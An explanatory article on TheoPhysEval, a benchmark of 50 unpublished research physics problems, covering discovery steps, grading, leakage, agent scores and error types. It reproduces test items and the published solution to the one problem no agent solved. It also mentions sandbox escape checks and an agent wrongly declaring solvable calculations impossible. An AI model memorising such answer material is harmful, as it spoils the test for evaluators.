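# Can AI that solved 49 of 50 physics problems drive discovery in physics?

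## What was reported and how a physics discovery is made

Theoretical physicists describe nature with mathematical theories and work out what follows from them. Experimental physicists make the measurements that show whether a theory is right. In October 2026 a group of physicists published TheoPhysEval, a test of how much of the theorists' work artificial intelligence can do unaided. It consists of 50 research-level problems whose answers, as far as the group knew, nobody had published. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had released in September, scored highest, working through the company's coding agent, Codex. When it could search the web as well as run code, Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under three dollars a problem. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *TheoPhysEval* that a world expert in the right specialty would need about a day or less for a typical problem,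 and that experts from neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

The test came from outside OpenAI. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, coordinated it with Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. Physicists from several countries supplied the problems.

The score reached the general press at the end of November, a little over a week after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the timing of the announcement shaped the coverage. The New York Times article (Chang, 2026), translated into Russian as *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, opens with Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College who is hurrying to finish a piece of work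 before an AI model does. The Russian page has one title about whether physics is next after mathematics and another that describes physics as a field where AI is "powerless", which the article does not support. Estadão's Portuguese version, *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo*, has a more accurate line under its headline: the agent solved 49 problems, but researchers think such machines still lack the taste to choose which questions are worth asking.

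Sky News Arabia's *حل 49 من 50 مسألة* ("49 of 50 problems solved") took the score as evidence that AI tools can help with complex calculations, but left open whether they could lead to a discovery that changes our understanding of nature. Two weeks earlier, in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) had taken for granted that AI could do such calculations and asked what was left for theorists to do.

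The answer to one of these questions may be yes while the answer to another is no. Knowing how an idea about nature becomes an established fact helps explain why.

### Six steps, and one ray of light

Chandra and colleagues describe their profession in roughly this order. Physicists construct theories of the physical world, ask the right high-level questions of those theories, and convert the questions into concrete calculations. Only then, in the fourth step, do they reach a calculation whose answer someone else can verify. Checking the result and comparing it with experiment can be added as the fifth and sixth steps.

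The bending of starlight by the Sun is a convenient example to follow through all of them, because the mathematics takes only a few lines and two theories predict different amounts of bending.

**Building a theory.** In Isaac Newton's theory, gravity is a force between masses. The theory doesn't describe light, so applying it to a light ray requires assuming that light consists of particles that fall as other matter does. In general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, gravity is the curvature of space and time caused by mass, rather than a force, and light takes the straightest path available through them.

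**Asking a question.** Most questions a physicist could ask don't help to tell the two theories apart, because the theories give the same answer or the difference is too small to measure. One useful question is whether a ray of light bends as it passes the Sun, and by how much. The theories' predictions differ by a factor of two, and the telescopes of the time could just measure the effect.

**Turning the question into a calculation.** The real Sun rotates, bulges very slightly at its equator and has a hot atmosphere and planets around it. The physicist drops all of this and keeps a perfect sphere of mass M, at rest, with a ray passing at a distance b from its centre. Because the bending will be tiny, the physicist can also safely add up the sideways pull along the straight line the ray would have followed without it. Simplifications like these look obvious afterwards. The physicist John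 Sous argues in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that deciding which calculations matter, and which form of the question to tackle, is usually the hardest part of physics.

**Calculating.** Take the Newtonian particle first. At a distance x along its path from the point nearest the Sun, its sideways acceleration is GMb/(b² + x²)^(3/2), where G is the gravitational constant. Summed over the whole path, at the speed of light c, this gives a sideways speed of 2GM/(bc). Dividing by c turns the speed into an angle:

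Newtonian theory: 2GM/(c²b)

For a ray that just grazes the Sun's edge the angle comes to 0.87 arcseconds, an arcsecond being 1/3600 of a degree. General relativity contains a contribution of the same size, and the curvature of space adds a second one equal to it:

General relativity: 4GM/(c²b)

That makes 1.75 arcseconds, about the angle that a two-centimetre coin covers at a distance of 2.4 kilometres.

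**Checking.** A physicist can check much of this without making an observation. GM/c² is a length, so dividing it by b gives a pure number, as it should for an angle. The bending is zero when there is no mass, and it fades away far from the Sun. A second derivation by another route, or a computer program that traces the ray's exact path, would catch subtler mistakes. Both formulas pass all these tests. The correct answer is 0.87 in one theory and 1.75 in the other, and further calculation can't show which one the Sun produces.

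**Comparing with experiment.** In 1919, astronomers could photograph stars close to the Sun only during a total eclipse. British expeditions did so on 29 May of that year, from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe off West Africa, and compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken at night. One telescope at Sobral gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds, and the Príncipe photographs gave 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure. Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and Charles Davidson, who reported the results, set this value aside because the Sun's heat seemed to have spoiled the telescope's focus. In 1979, a re-measurement of that telescope's plates with modern equipment gave 1.55, which supports a decision that might otherwise look questionable. Radio astronomers have since confirmed the relativistic value far more precisely.

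Researchers seldom go through the steps once and in order. Tess Smidt, who works on machine learning at MIT, writes of a "continuous cycle between measurement, simulation, analysis, and theory", and the starlight prediction is a good example. Einstein first calculated the bending in 1911, when his theory was incomplete, and got 0.83 arcseconds, essentially the Newtonian value. A German expedition travelled to Crimea to measure it during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russian authorities interned the astronomers. By the time anyone had usable photographs, Einstein had finished the theory and doubled the prediction.

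### Agents, verifiable problems and formal proofs

Chandra and colleagues tested agents rather than bare language models. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing. An agent is a language model with software (a "harness") that lets it use tools. Tools matter for physics because an agent working on the starlight problem can look up the equations, write and run a script that traces the ray, and correct the script if the output makes no sense, all before a person sees anything.

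A verifiable problem is one whose final answer a grader can compare with a known number or expression. "By how many arcseconds does a ray grazing the Sun bend, according to general relativity?" is verifiable, whereas "What replaces general relativity at the centre of a black hole?" is not, because there is no known answer to compare with. Verifiable problems make large tests easy to grade. TheoPhysEval used automated grading that checked only final answers, so an agent that reached the right number through a faulty argument would still have passed. The contributors tried to limit this by choosing problems whose answers were hard to guess.

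Mathematicians can check their results more strictly, using formal proofs. A formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, so a computer can check that every step follows from the steps before it, and people can trust the proof without having to follow it themselves. According to *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), from the Chinese science outlet Guokr (果壳), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines of code, and a machine checked them line by line.

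A physicist could use the same tool, up to a point. She could write a formal proof that the equations of general relativity lead to 4GM/(c²b) for a distant ray, and another that Newton's equations, with falling particles of light, lead to 2GM/(c²b). The computer would accept both proofs, because each establishes only what follows from its premises. In physics the premises are also in question, and a formal proof can't settle which set is right.

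### What counts as a discovery

Physicists use the word "result" for several quite different achievements, and much of the disagreement about AI and physics comes from sliding between them.

In 1801 the German astronomer Johann von Soldner calculated that, under Newton's theory, the Sun should bend light by 0.84 arcseconds. This was a *calculated result*, a new consequence within an accepted theory or model. His method was sound, but the Sun does not bend light by that amount. General relativity in 1915 was a *theoretical proposal*, a new theory, principle or mechanism that experiment has not yet tested. It already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, which is one reason astronomers took it seriously enough to sail to Brazil to test it, but its new predictions were still unconfirmed. In November 1919, when the astronomers announced their measurements, the relativistic bending of light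 became a *confirmed discovery*, a claim about nature that observation or experiment has borne out.

"Driving discovery" means something different in each case. For calculated results, an AI system would have to produce correct consequences of known theories faster than physicists do, in greater number, or in places they could not reach. TheoPhysEval bears directly on this, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. Kagan-Kans starts from this conclusion in asking what remains for theorists.

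A theoretical proposal requires more. The system would have to find a principle or mechanism that fits all existing measurements and that physicists think is worth testing. The Times article's comparison with mathematics fits best here, because a person or a machine can finish a proposal on paper, just as they can a proof. As of October 2026, AI had achieved little of this kind. Chandra and colleagues, who had reason to promote what agents can do, wrote that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

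Sky News Arabia asked about a discovery that changes our understanding of nature, which means a confirmed discovery. For that, the system needs measurements as well as ideas. It might suggest which quantity to measure, help design the instrument or analyse the photographs, but someone still has to make the observations, which can mean waiting for an eclipse. The Greek outlet Newpost retold the Times article in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) and stated this limit in its headline: solutions are not enough without experiments.

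### Which steps the 50 problems cover

Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that the solver uses known techniques to extend an existing result. One concerns a fluid flowing over a flat plate. The contributor specified the flow and a height above the plate, and asked for the typical width of the disturbances that form at that height. Physicists have used the relevant theory, the Navier–Stokes equations, for fluids since the nineteenth century. The agent has to set up a simulated region of fluid, solve the equations numerically, extract the velocities at the specified height and report the width as a single number.

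| Step | Who did it in the 50 problems |
|---|---|
| Build a theory | Earlier physicists; no problem called for a new physical theory |
| Ask a question | The contributor |
| Turn it into a calculation | The contributor in part, the agent in part |
| Calculate | The agent |
| Check the result | The agent, if it chose to; the graders compared only final answers |
| Compare with experiment | Nobody; the test involved no new measurements |

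The row on turning the question into a calculation is arguable. In the flat-plate problem, the agent decides how large a region to simulate and how to get a width from a table of velocities, and these decisions are part of doing physics. But the contributor had already chosen a quantity with a definite value and obtained that value, so the agent could rely on known methods to reach an answer. A researcher with an open question has no such assurance and may spend months finding out that the calculation is impossible or pointless.

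The one problem that Astra missed is the closest to the first step. The agent received a curve and had to find a differential equation that would produce it, a small version of what a theorist does with unexplained data. No other agent solved it either. This supports few conclusions, because it is one problem and its solution depends partly on a play on the prompt's wording.

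## How the 50 problems were collected, run and graded

TheoPhysEval grew out of a single problem. According to Kagan-Kans, in the spring of 2026 Suvrat Raju gave a leading AI model a question whose answer he had worked out but never published. The Chinese outlet 果壳 puts the trial in May. Language models train on much of the internet, so a model may reproduce a solution posted there, but this is far less likely if the answer is unpublished. The model got the problem wrong but did better than Raju had expected, and he decided to repeat the trial properly, with problems from many physicists.

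He and Netrapalli started the evaluation, recruited the experts and advised. Four moderators refined the problems, wrote the code and ran the agents. Thirty-two of the paper's 35 authors, including Raju, contributed problems. Twenty-two authors work at Indian institutions, eight of them at Raju's centre, and most of the others work at American universities.

Netrapalli is the only author from an AI company. He works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, so a Gemini win could have raised concerns about a conflict of interest, but the Gemini model came third of the five tested. OpenAI has a looser tie to the project. According to Kagan-Kans, it gives one of the contributors, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, a free subscription to an expensive tier of ChatGPT. Karch supplied problems and answers, but the moderators ran the agents.

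### Choosing the problems

Chandra and colleagues required each problem to relate to current research and to have a known solution that was simple to verify, difficult to guess, and that nobody could look up in the literature or anywhere else. They also asked contributors not to publish their solutions in the near future.

These conditions rule out most of the work a physicist would be proud of. An open problem has no known answer to grade against, and a physicist who has just solved an important one will want to publish the solution, as the organisers advised. That leaves research results that their owners are willing to leave unpublished. Even for these, Raju wrote on his blog, contributors had to give up a possible publication or "undertake a small research project just for us".

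Some contributors used a result from their notes that they had never written up. More often, they changed a calculation from one of their recent papers. For example, in 2024 three of the contributors published a study of heavy particles in a fluid with two vortices that circle each other. Some particles end up trapped, depending on where they start. The flow in that study weakens with distance r from a vortex as 1/r. For the test problem, the contributors changed this to 1/r^1.5, and the solver must work out how large an area the trapped particles come from. The new areas can't be guessed from the old ones, but the contributors could calculate them by editing their own code.

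Anyone else, whether a physicist or an agent, must find the original paper, understand it, rebuild the calculation and then adapt it. Supervisors often set such exercises for new graduate students, and researchers sometimes use the same approach to write what Chandra and colleagues call "incremental papers". The problems are called "turn-the-crank" because the method already exists, though learning to use it takes years.

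The organisers asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of, and kept those that AI could already solve. Makers of adversarial benchmarks keep only the questions that current models fail. The same models score lower on such benchmarks, so percentages from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly. Including problems that AI could already solve suits the question of how much of theorists' ordinary calculation an agent can do.

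| Theme | Problems | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum field theory | 7 | Decide whether two theories with 13 gauge groups each describe the same physics |
| Gravitation and cosmology | 6 | Estimate the fluctuations in the energy that reaches an observer a light year from its source |
| Classical physics | 5 | Follow one charge around another under an altered law of electromagnetism |
| Stochastic processes and biological physics | 5 | Find the best strategies for two viruses competing for the same bacteria |
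| Quantum phases of matter | 5 | Calculate the lowest energy of 18 interacting spins |
| Scattering amplitudes | 5 | Derive a series for π from a string-theory formula and see how fast it converges |
| Holography and entanglement | 5 | Find the Page time of a black string |
| Electronic structure theory | 4 | Write a program that calculates the electron energies in a crystal |
| Nonequilibrium statistical mechanics | 3 | Find how strongly one can shake a model glass before it yields |
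| Lattice theories | 3 | Calculate the energy of mutually repelling electrons on a 16-by-16 grid |
| Particle physics | 2 | Calculate how often axions turn into light inside a solid |

Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems. The number of problems varies by field, partly because the organisers invited people from their own networks, and partly because quantum field theory supplies many hard calculations with definite answers while other fields supply few. The two problems on particle physics are weak evidence for any claim about that field.

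The 50 problems are also not 50 independent trials, because some are closely related. The four on electronic structure form one project, in which each program uses the output of the one before. Three of the seven in quantum field theory are the same question applied to different pairs of theories. Two others, under different themes, start from the same particle collision with three emitted photons. An agent that can solve one of these problems can probably solve the related ones. At least one problem, a guessing game for two players hiding in three holes, involves no physics.

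### A worked example: the Page time of a black string

The problem that Chandra and colleagues explain most fully has a two-sentence prompt. The solver must imagine a "black string" between two "branes", each angled π/10 (18 degrees) from the vertical in a four-dimensional spacetime called AdS₄, and find the Page time.

Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes slowly give off radiation. The radiation is entangled with the hole, meaning that neither can be fully described without the other, and physicists measure this entanglement by an entropy. In Hawking's calculation the entropy grows for as long as the hole radiates. Don Page argued in 1993 that if quantum mechanics holds and no information disappears, the entropy must stop growing while the hole is still radiating, at a point physicists call the Page time.

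Nobody can yet do the full calculation for a real black hole, so theorists use model universes in which they can calculate entropy from geometry. AdS, or anti-de Sitter space, is a spacetime with constant negative curvature. In it, they can use holography, a correspondence between gravity in a region of space and a quantum theory without gravity on the region's edge. An entropy in the quantum theory corresponds to the area of the smallest surface in the space that meets certain conditions. A black string is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. The branes are sheets where the space ends, and the defect is the line where they meet.

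This idealised black string has two outside regions, joined through its interior, and each region has a defect. The smaller of two kinds of surface determines the entropy. One kind runs from a defect to a brane, and its area never changes. The other runs through the horizon from one defect to the other, and its area grows with time because the space inside the horizon stretches. The entropy therefore rises at first, then levels off once the surface through the horizon is as large as the surfaces that end on a brane. The solver has to find when the entropy levels off.

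In 2020 Raju, Karch, Lisa Randall and others had studied a similar problem in five dimensions. Dropping to four changes the equations in a few places. Let u measure the distance from the defect, with the horizon at u = 1, and let μ be the angle between the branes at which a point lies. The factor that describes the pull of the black string is then

five dimensions: h(u) = 1 − u³

four dimensions: h(u) = 1 − u²

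A surface that ends on a brane is a curve u(μ), extended along the remaining directions. With u′ for the slope of the curve, and leaving out a constant factor, its area is

five dimensions: ∫ √(u² + u′²/h) / (u sin μ)³ dμ

four dimensions: ∫ √(u² + u′²/h) / (u sin μ)² dμ

The solver needs to find the curve that minimizes the integral for four dimensions. This leads to a differential equation that no formula solves, so the solver must do the rest numerically.

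The numerical work has two pitfalls. First, some terms of the equation become infinite at the ends of the curve, so a program that starts there fails. The usual remedy is to approximate the solution near the end with the first few terms of a series, worked out beforehand, and start the program a short distance away. Second, the conditions known at each end are not enough to determine the curve from that end alone. At the brane, for example, the surface must arrive at a right angle, as a soap film does at a wall, but the point of arrival is unknown. In the "shooting" method, the program starts from a guess for that point, follows the equation to the far end, measures how far the curve misses its target, then corrects the guess and tries again.

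Raju, who had helped write the original paper, needed about a day to adapt the old calculation and do the new one accurately. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, only a few experts knew both the physics and the numerical methods, and that these experts would have needed several days. No single step is deep, but a solver who reuses a formula from five dimensions unchanged gets a wrong number that looks reasonable.

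### Running the agents

The organisers tested five agents, all in harnesses already on the market: GPT-6 Astra in Codex, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity, and two Chinese models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code. They set every model to its highest reasoning effort. Each agent received a prompt, sometimes with data files or reference papers, and then worked without hints. Physicists usually check an agent's output, object and ask again, and Chandra and colleagues believe that such feedback would substantially raise even the weakest agents' scores.

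Each agent attempted all the problems under two conditions. On the realistic track, which is closest to how a physicist would use it, the agent could search the web and use local tools, such as a programming language. On the isolated track, it had the local tools but no web search, so it had to supply formulas from what the model had learned in training. The isolated agents ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and an automated search of their logs found no escapes. Comparing the two tracks shows whether agents succeeded by looking things up or by already knowing them. Most agents scored almost the same on both.

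Each task ran on a rented Google machine with two virtual processors, 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of storage, less than an ordinary laptop has. An agent failed a problem if it had not finished after eight hours, but the linked electronic-structure problems had a limit of 20 hours in total. The organisers did not limit cost or the amount of text an agent could generate. These settings make the test cheap to repeat, but they exclude the many physics calculations that need a supercomputer.

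To save time and money, the organisers ran the full set only once per agent and track. Language models' output is partly random, so a second run could give a different score. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would solve 45 on average, but a single run would typically give between 43 and 47. A gap of two or three problems is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

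A few weeks later, another group published *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of 56 tasks that 42 physicists built from their own research, including experimental work. The agent has to review the literature, plan the research, carry it out and write a manuscript. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for a total of 168 attempts. An attempt passed only if the work was both correct and publishable, as judged by automatic checks and experts' marking criteria. No configuration passed more than 46 of the 168. This result doesn't contradict a near-perfect score on TheoPhysEval, because the tasks differ as well as the grading. But it suggests that passing depends heavily on whether the grader reads all the work or only the final answer.

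### Turning formulas into numbers

Formulas are hard to grade because a correct answer can be written in many equivalent forms. General relativity's prediction for the bending of starlight, 4GM/(c²b), is the same as 2r/b if r stands for 2GM/c², the radius of a black hole with the Sun's mass. In a long calculation, the number of equivalent forms grows quickly. A language model could translate each answer into standard notation and compare it with the expert's, but it can make mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues instead specified values for the quantities in a problem and graded the resulting numbers. They also specified values for quantities that the solution doesn't need, so that the list of inputs doesn't reveal the formula.

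Their example concerns axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter. The original question was at what rate axions turn into photons by scattering off the electrons in a solid. The answer is a formula containing the solid's dielectric function, which describes how the material responds to electric fields. The organisers then specified a material whose electrons can absorb energy only in portions of 16.6 electronvolts. They fixed its refractive index at 1.5, the axion's speed at a thousandth of the speed of light, and the strength of the axion's coupling to light. The agent had to report the rates for axions with masses of 25 and 15 electronvolts. The lighter axion has too little energy for the electrons to absorb, so its rate should be zero. The rate for the heavier one is a number that nobody would guess by chance.

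Some problems combine several results into one number. For the vortices, the agent had to calculate three areas, multiply two of them by large round numbers and add everything up, so an error in any of them would probably make the total wrong. The required accuracy varies from about 1% for some simulations to 5 parts in 100 billion for a calculation of particle scattering. The prompt for one problem on black-hole geometries restricts two constants to the values −1, 0 and 1, but later sets them to 3 and 2, presumably to make the answer harder to guess. The algebra still works with these values, though they don't quite fit the physics.

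Grading only the final answer can misjudge an agent's work in either direction. An agent that derives the right formula but slips when putting in the numbers fails the problem, although a physicist would have found its work useful. Faulty reasoning is unlikely to produce a correct eight-digit answer by luck. A lucky pass is more likely on the problem about four-quark particles, where the answer is a count of mathematical structures and so a whole number, perhaps a small one. In the electronic-structure problems, the agent also had to submit a report with tests of its program's accuracy, but nobody graded those. *First Proof*, a comparable test in mathematics with unpublished research problems, relies on human experts to read the whole proof. That takes far more labour, but it can catch a faulty argument that reaches a correct conclusion.

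One problem, in which Astra failed to find the equation of a curve, was not converted at all. Many equations might fit, so the organisers were willing to accept any that matched the curve well by eye.

### Leaks, ambiguities and the answer key

The answers were unpublished, but some contributors used AI tools while solving their own problems, and Chandra and colleagues say they can't rule out leakage. If a contributor typed a problem and its solution into a chatbot, the text might have ended up in the training data of a later model. It is unknown how many contributors did this. Leakage on a scale that would explain the whole result seems improbable, because only a few months passed between the project's start in the spring and OpenAI's release of Astra in early September. Expert answers reached with a model's help are also not a fully independent check on models.

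A leak through the web would have affected only the realistic track. A solution to one problem, about how much energy passes through the boundary between two quantum systems, appeared in a paper only after the runs were complete.

Two prompts were ambiguous. The problem about a series for π uses a formula that has several versions, and the prompt doesn't specify which one. The prompt for a problem about wormholes doesn't specify how to normalise certain quantities, and physicists follow different conventions. An automated analysis revealed both gaps after the final runs, and the organisers then widened the answer key to allow for the conventions that the agents had used. Changing a key after seeing the answers is normally bad practice, but the alternative here was to fail an agent for a choice that the prompt left open. The two problems also have little effect on Astra's score. It passed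 both, so leaving them out would give it 47 of 48 instead of 49 of 50. The organisers warn that other ambiguities may have gone unnoticed. They also corrected several of the experts' answers after Astra disagreed with them, which raises a larger question about who checks the key.

AI agents, including Astra, Gemini and Opus, helped to write the evaluation code and analyse the results, so the systems under test helped to run the test. Comparing a number with a reference value leaves little room for favouritism, though, and outsiders can check for it because the organisers have put the prompts, solutions and configuration online. Anyone can also repeat the runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance. However, the test will be less useful in future because the next generation of models may have read the published answers. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there will be no second version.

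## What the five agents scored and where they failed

With web search, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, Opus 46, and the other three agents between 21 and 34. Without search, Astra's score fell to 46, level with Opus, while GLM unexpectedly did better than it had with search. Astra's score with search was initially in the high 80s in percentage terms, and rose to 98% after experts found and corrected mistakes in several of their own answers.

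| Agent | Solved, realistic track | Solved, isolated track | Cost per problem, realistic | Cost per problem, isolated | Tokens per problem, realistic | Output tokens among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 | $1.90 | 0.75 million | 18,000 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.51 | 4.2 million | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 | $1.81 | 12.1 million | 115,000 |
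| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 | $0.72 | 20.5 million | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 | $7.43 | 19.4 million | 194,000 |

GLM's costs are at list price. The organisers had a subscription, which brought the real figure down to about $1.80 per attempt.

Chandra and colleagues also published a grade and a cost for every attempt. All five agents solved the same ten problems on both tracks. Only Astra and Opus solved another five, and each did so on both tracks. These five include the Page time of the black string, the wormholes, and two of the three problems on lattice theories.

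### Tokens and money

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies charge by the token. Most of the tokens in the table are input, because whenever an agent runs a script or opens a web page, the model reads the result along with much of the earlier session. A long session therefore adds up to millions of tokens, even if the prompt is only two sentences.

The agents differ far more in token use than in cost, because their prices per token also differ. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, gave Astra's price at release as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, Astra's output accounts for about $46 of its $116 bill for the realistic track. DeepSeek wrote 25 times as much, but its total bill was $37. On the Page time problem alone, DeepSeek used 152 million tokens and got the wrong answer, while Astra solved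 it with about half a million.

Each agent's bill, divided by the number of problems it solved, was about $1.40 for DeepSeek, $2.40 for Astra, $2.80 for Gemini and $5.20 for Opus. But almost half of DeepSeek's answers are wrong, and a physicist who doesn't know which ones must check them all. An hour of that physicist's time costs more than any agent's attempt at a typical problem. Astra's cost per problem ranged from $0.42 to $10.30, with the highest for the problem about particles trapped between two vortices.

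These prices are for the September models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the November version gives better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

The table doesn't rank the companies, either. The organisers tested Opus rather than Anthropic's top model at the time, Fable 5.1, which the company had released on 2 September, according to 李. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line. Chandra and colleagues also think DeepSeek and GLM might do better in other harnesses.

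### How much a single run can support

Each score estimates how often the agent would succeed on many problems of the same kind. A 95% Wilson interval, which suits scores close to 100%, shows the uncertainty. It contains every underlying success rate p for which the observed share of solved problems lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where a standard error is √(p(1 − p)/50).

If an agent's true success rate p is 90%, its average score is 45 and 1.96 standard errors come to 4.2 problems, so a score of 49 is just within that range. If p is 85%, 49 is outside the range. The 95% interval for p is about 90% to 99.6% for Astra's 49, about 81% to 97% for a score of 46, and about 54% to 79% for Gemini's 34.

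Astra's and Opus's intervals overlap, but because both agents attempted the same problems, the problems that only one of them solved give a better comparison. On the realistic track there are three, and Astra solved all of them. If the agents were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one to solve a given problem, and the same agent would solve all three by luck with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. On the isolated track, the agents' scores are equal, but each solved three problems that the other missed.

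On the realistic track, Opus solved every problem that Gemini solved and twelve more (p = 0.0005). The same test gives p = 0.12 for the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek. The data therefore support two groups, with Astra and Opus well ahead of the other three, better than they support a ranking from one to five.

All of this arithmetic treats the problems as a random sample, which they aren't, because nobody has a list of all the calculations in theoretical physics to draw from. At best, the intervals estimate how the agents would do on more problems from the same contributors under the same rules.

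Some of the problems are linked, which affected GLM's score most. On the realistic track, GLM made a sign error early in the linked electronic-structure project and failed all four parts. On the isolated track it passed all four, including a calculation for magnesium diboride that neither Gemini nor DeepSeek managed on either track. That one error accounts for four of the five points by which GLM did better without the web. The links affect Astra's result less. If each group of closely related problems counts as one, its score becomes 43 of 44, and the lower end of its interval falls from 90% to 88%.

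The intervals also don't account for ambiguous prompts or mistakes in the answer key. Only Astra solved the problem about a series for π, which is one of the two with an ambiguous prompt. Without that problem, Astra's lead over Opus shrinks to two problems.

Results on other tests are very different. Sous points out that on CritPt, another set of research-level physics problems, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% and Astra did no better. Chandra and colleagues judge their own problems to be more advanced on average, and cite evidence that some of the other tests were graded inaccurately. Grading errors can change a score much more than chance variation between runs.

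### The problem that no agent solved

In this problem, the agents see a curve and try to find an autonomous differential equation that produces it. Such an equation is a rule for how a quantity changes, and the rule stays the same at all times. The equation can have at most five terms, with round coefficients between −1000 and 1000 and no derivatives above first order. An agent can answer 0 if it concludes that no such equation exists.

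Most people would take this as a request for a textbook first-order equation, in which the slope of the curve depends only on its present height. The published solution is

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

The term with f(t − 1) is a delay, which makes the slope now depend on the height one unit of time ago. The two terms with D are fractional derivatives. Applying a derivative of order 1/2 twice gives the ordinary first derivative, and the orders 1/5 and 1/3 extend the same idea. Unlike an ordinary derivative, which depends only on the curve near a point, a fractional derivative depends on the curve's whole past. Since 1/5 and 1/3 are smaller than 1, the solution satisfies the literal wording of the prompt.

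The equation also needs a starting history. The solution sets f to −1.1 during the unit of time before zero. The last two terms then cancel for the first unit after zero, because 500 × (−1.1) + 550 = 0, and the curve stays close to zero. At t = 1 the cancellation ends and the curve starts to climb. The displayed range begins at zero, so a solver can see the climb but has to guess the earlier value of f that delayed it.

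This is an inverse problem, in which the solver is given the consequences and has to find the rule. In the rest of the test, the solver starts from a theory or a model and works out its consequences. In the starlight example, the forward problem is to derive 1.75 arcseconds from general relativity, and the inverse problem would be to arrive at general relativity from a list of angles. Setting an inverse problem only requires choosing an equation and having a computer plot its curve, but solving it requires searching through all the equations that might have produced that curve.

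果壳 describes the question as something of a trap, and Chandra and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, it might appear "unfair". They defend it by saying that researchers often have to infer a process from imprecise data and sometimes relax their initial assumptions. This defence is only partly convincing, because a physicist with a puzzling curve usually knows what kind of system produced it and can often take more measurements. The solver here can do neither, and the stated rules point towards the wrong family of equations.

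Astra may have been closer to the answer than its grade suggests. In a private chat outside the graded runs, it guessed that the equation would need fractional derivatives and delay terms, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients. In the graded run it spent $0.42 on this problem, the least it spent on any of the 50. Opus spent $16.72 and got no further. This was only one chat, but if it is typical, Astra had the unusual idea and failed at the search, which one would expect to be easy for a computer.

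Leaving the problem out as unfair would give Astra 49 of 49, with an interval from about 93% to 100%.

### Slips, misreadings and false impossibilities

Opus would have tied with Astra on the realistic track if it hadn't failed three problems, each for a different reason. For the particles trapped between vortices, Opus found the relevant paper and used its initial conditions instead of those in the prompt. It didn't make this mistake on the isolated track, where it couldn't read the paper. For the series for π, it drew a wrong conclusion on both tracks about how fast the series converges. On a problem about how the strength of a force changes with energy, Opus repeatedly hit its output length limit and never returned a valid answer. That attempt cost $13.03, about the same as its successful attempt on the isolated track.

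Only the error about π is plainly mathematical. A physicist who read Opus's work on the vortices would probably have noticed the wrong initial conditions, and she would have rerun the agent after the output failure. Opus's other recorded error was also small. On the isolated track, it set up one differential equation slightly wrong, but it solved the same problem when it had web access.

The weaker agents made errors that an expert would have spotted at once. With web access, Gemini and GLM found the paper on black strings in five dimensions and used its formulas unchanged in four. On the same problem without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek minimized the length of a curve instead of the area of a surface, which amounts to replacing (u sin μ)² in the four-dimensional formula with u sin μ. The two calculations coincide in a three-dimensional spacetime, where the surface is a curve, so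 the agents may have used the simplest case in the literature.

In another problem, the agents had to find the two lowest frequencies at which a field can oscillate in a geometry that resembles a black hole. On both tracks, GLM treated the problem as equivalent to a different one and solved that instead. Gemini with web access and DeepSeek without it started from the wrong set of basic solutions. In all these cases, the agent applied a familiar method where one of the method's conditions didn't hold, as students also do.

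Astra failed three more problems on the isolated track, but in a different way. These problems covered the flow over a flat plate, an electron that radiates under an altered law of electromagnetism, and a comparison of two theories with 12 gauge groups each. Astra wrongly declared two of them impossible to solve. It also spent much less on all three than it had with web access, for example $0.51 instead of $3.09 on the gauge theories.

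Astra probably didn't lack the knowledge for that comparison, since it solved the two sister problems, with 13 and 14 gauge groups, also without the web, for $3.19 and $1.73. More likely, it stopped too early, and a second run might have gone differently. Opus solved all three problems that Astra missed. For a physicist, a false claim that a calculation is impossible can be worse than a wrong number. A wrong number tends to cause trouble later and so get noticed, but a researcher who believes that a calculation can't be done may never return to it.

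### Have the agents memorised the literature?

Together, the five agents succeeded in 177 of 250 attempts with web search and 174 of 250 without it. Chandra and colleagues find this remarkable because many of the problems rely on detailed formulas from research papers that the prompts usually didn't supply. They infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature and can reproduce key formulas without looking them up.

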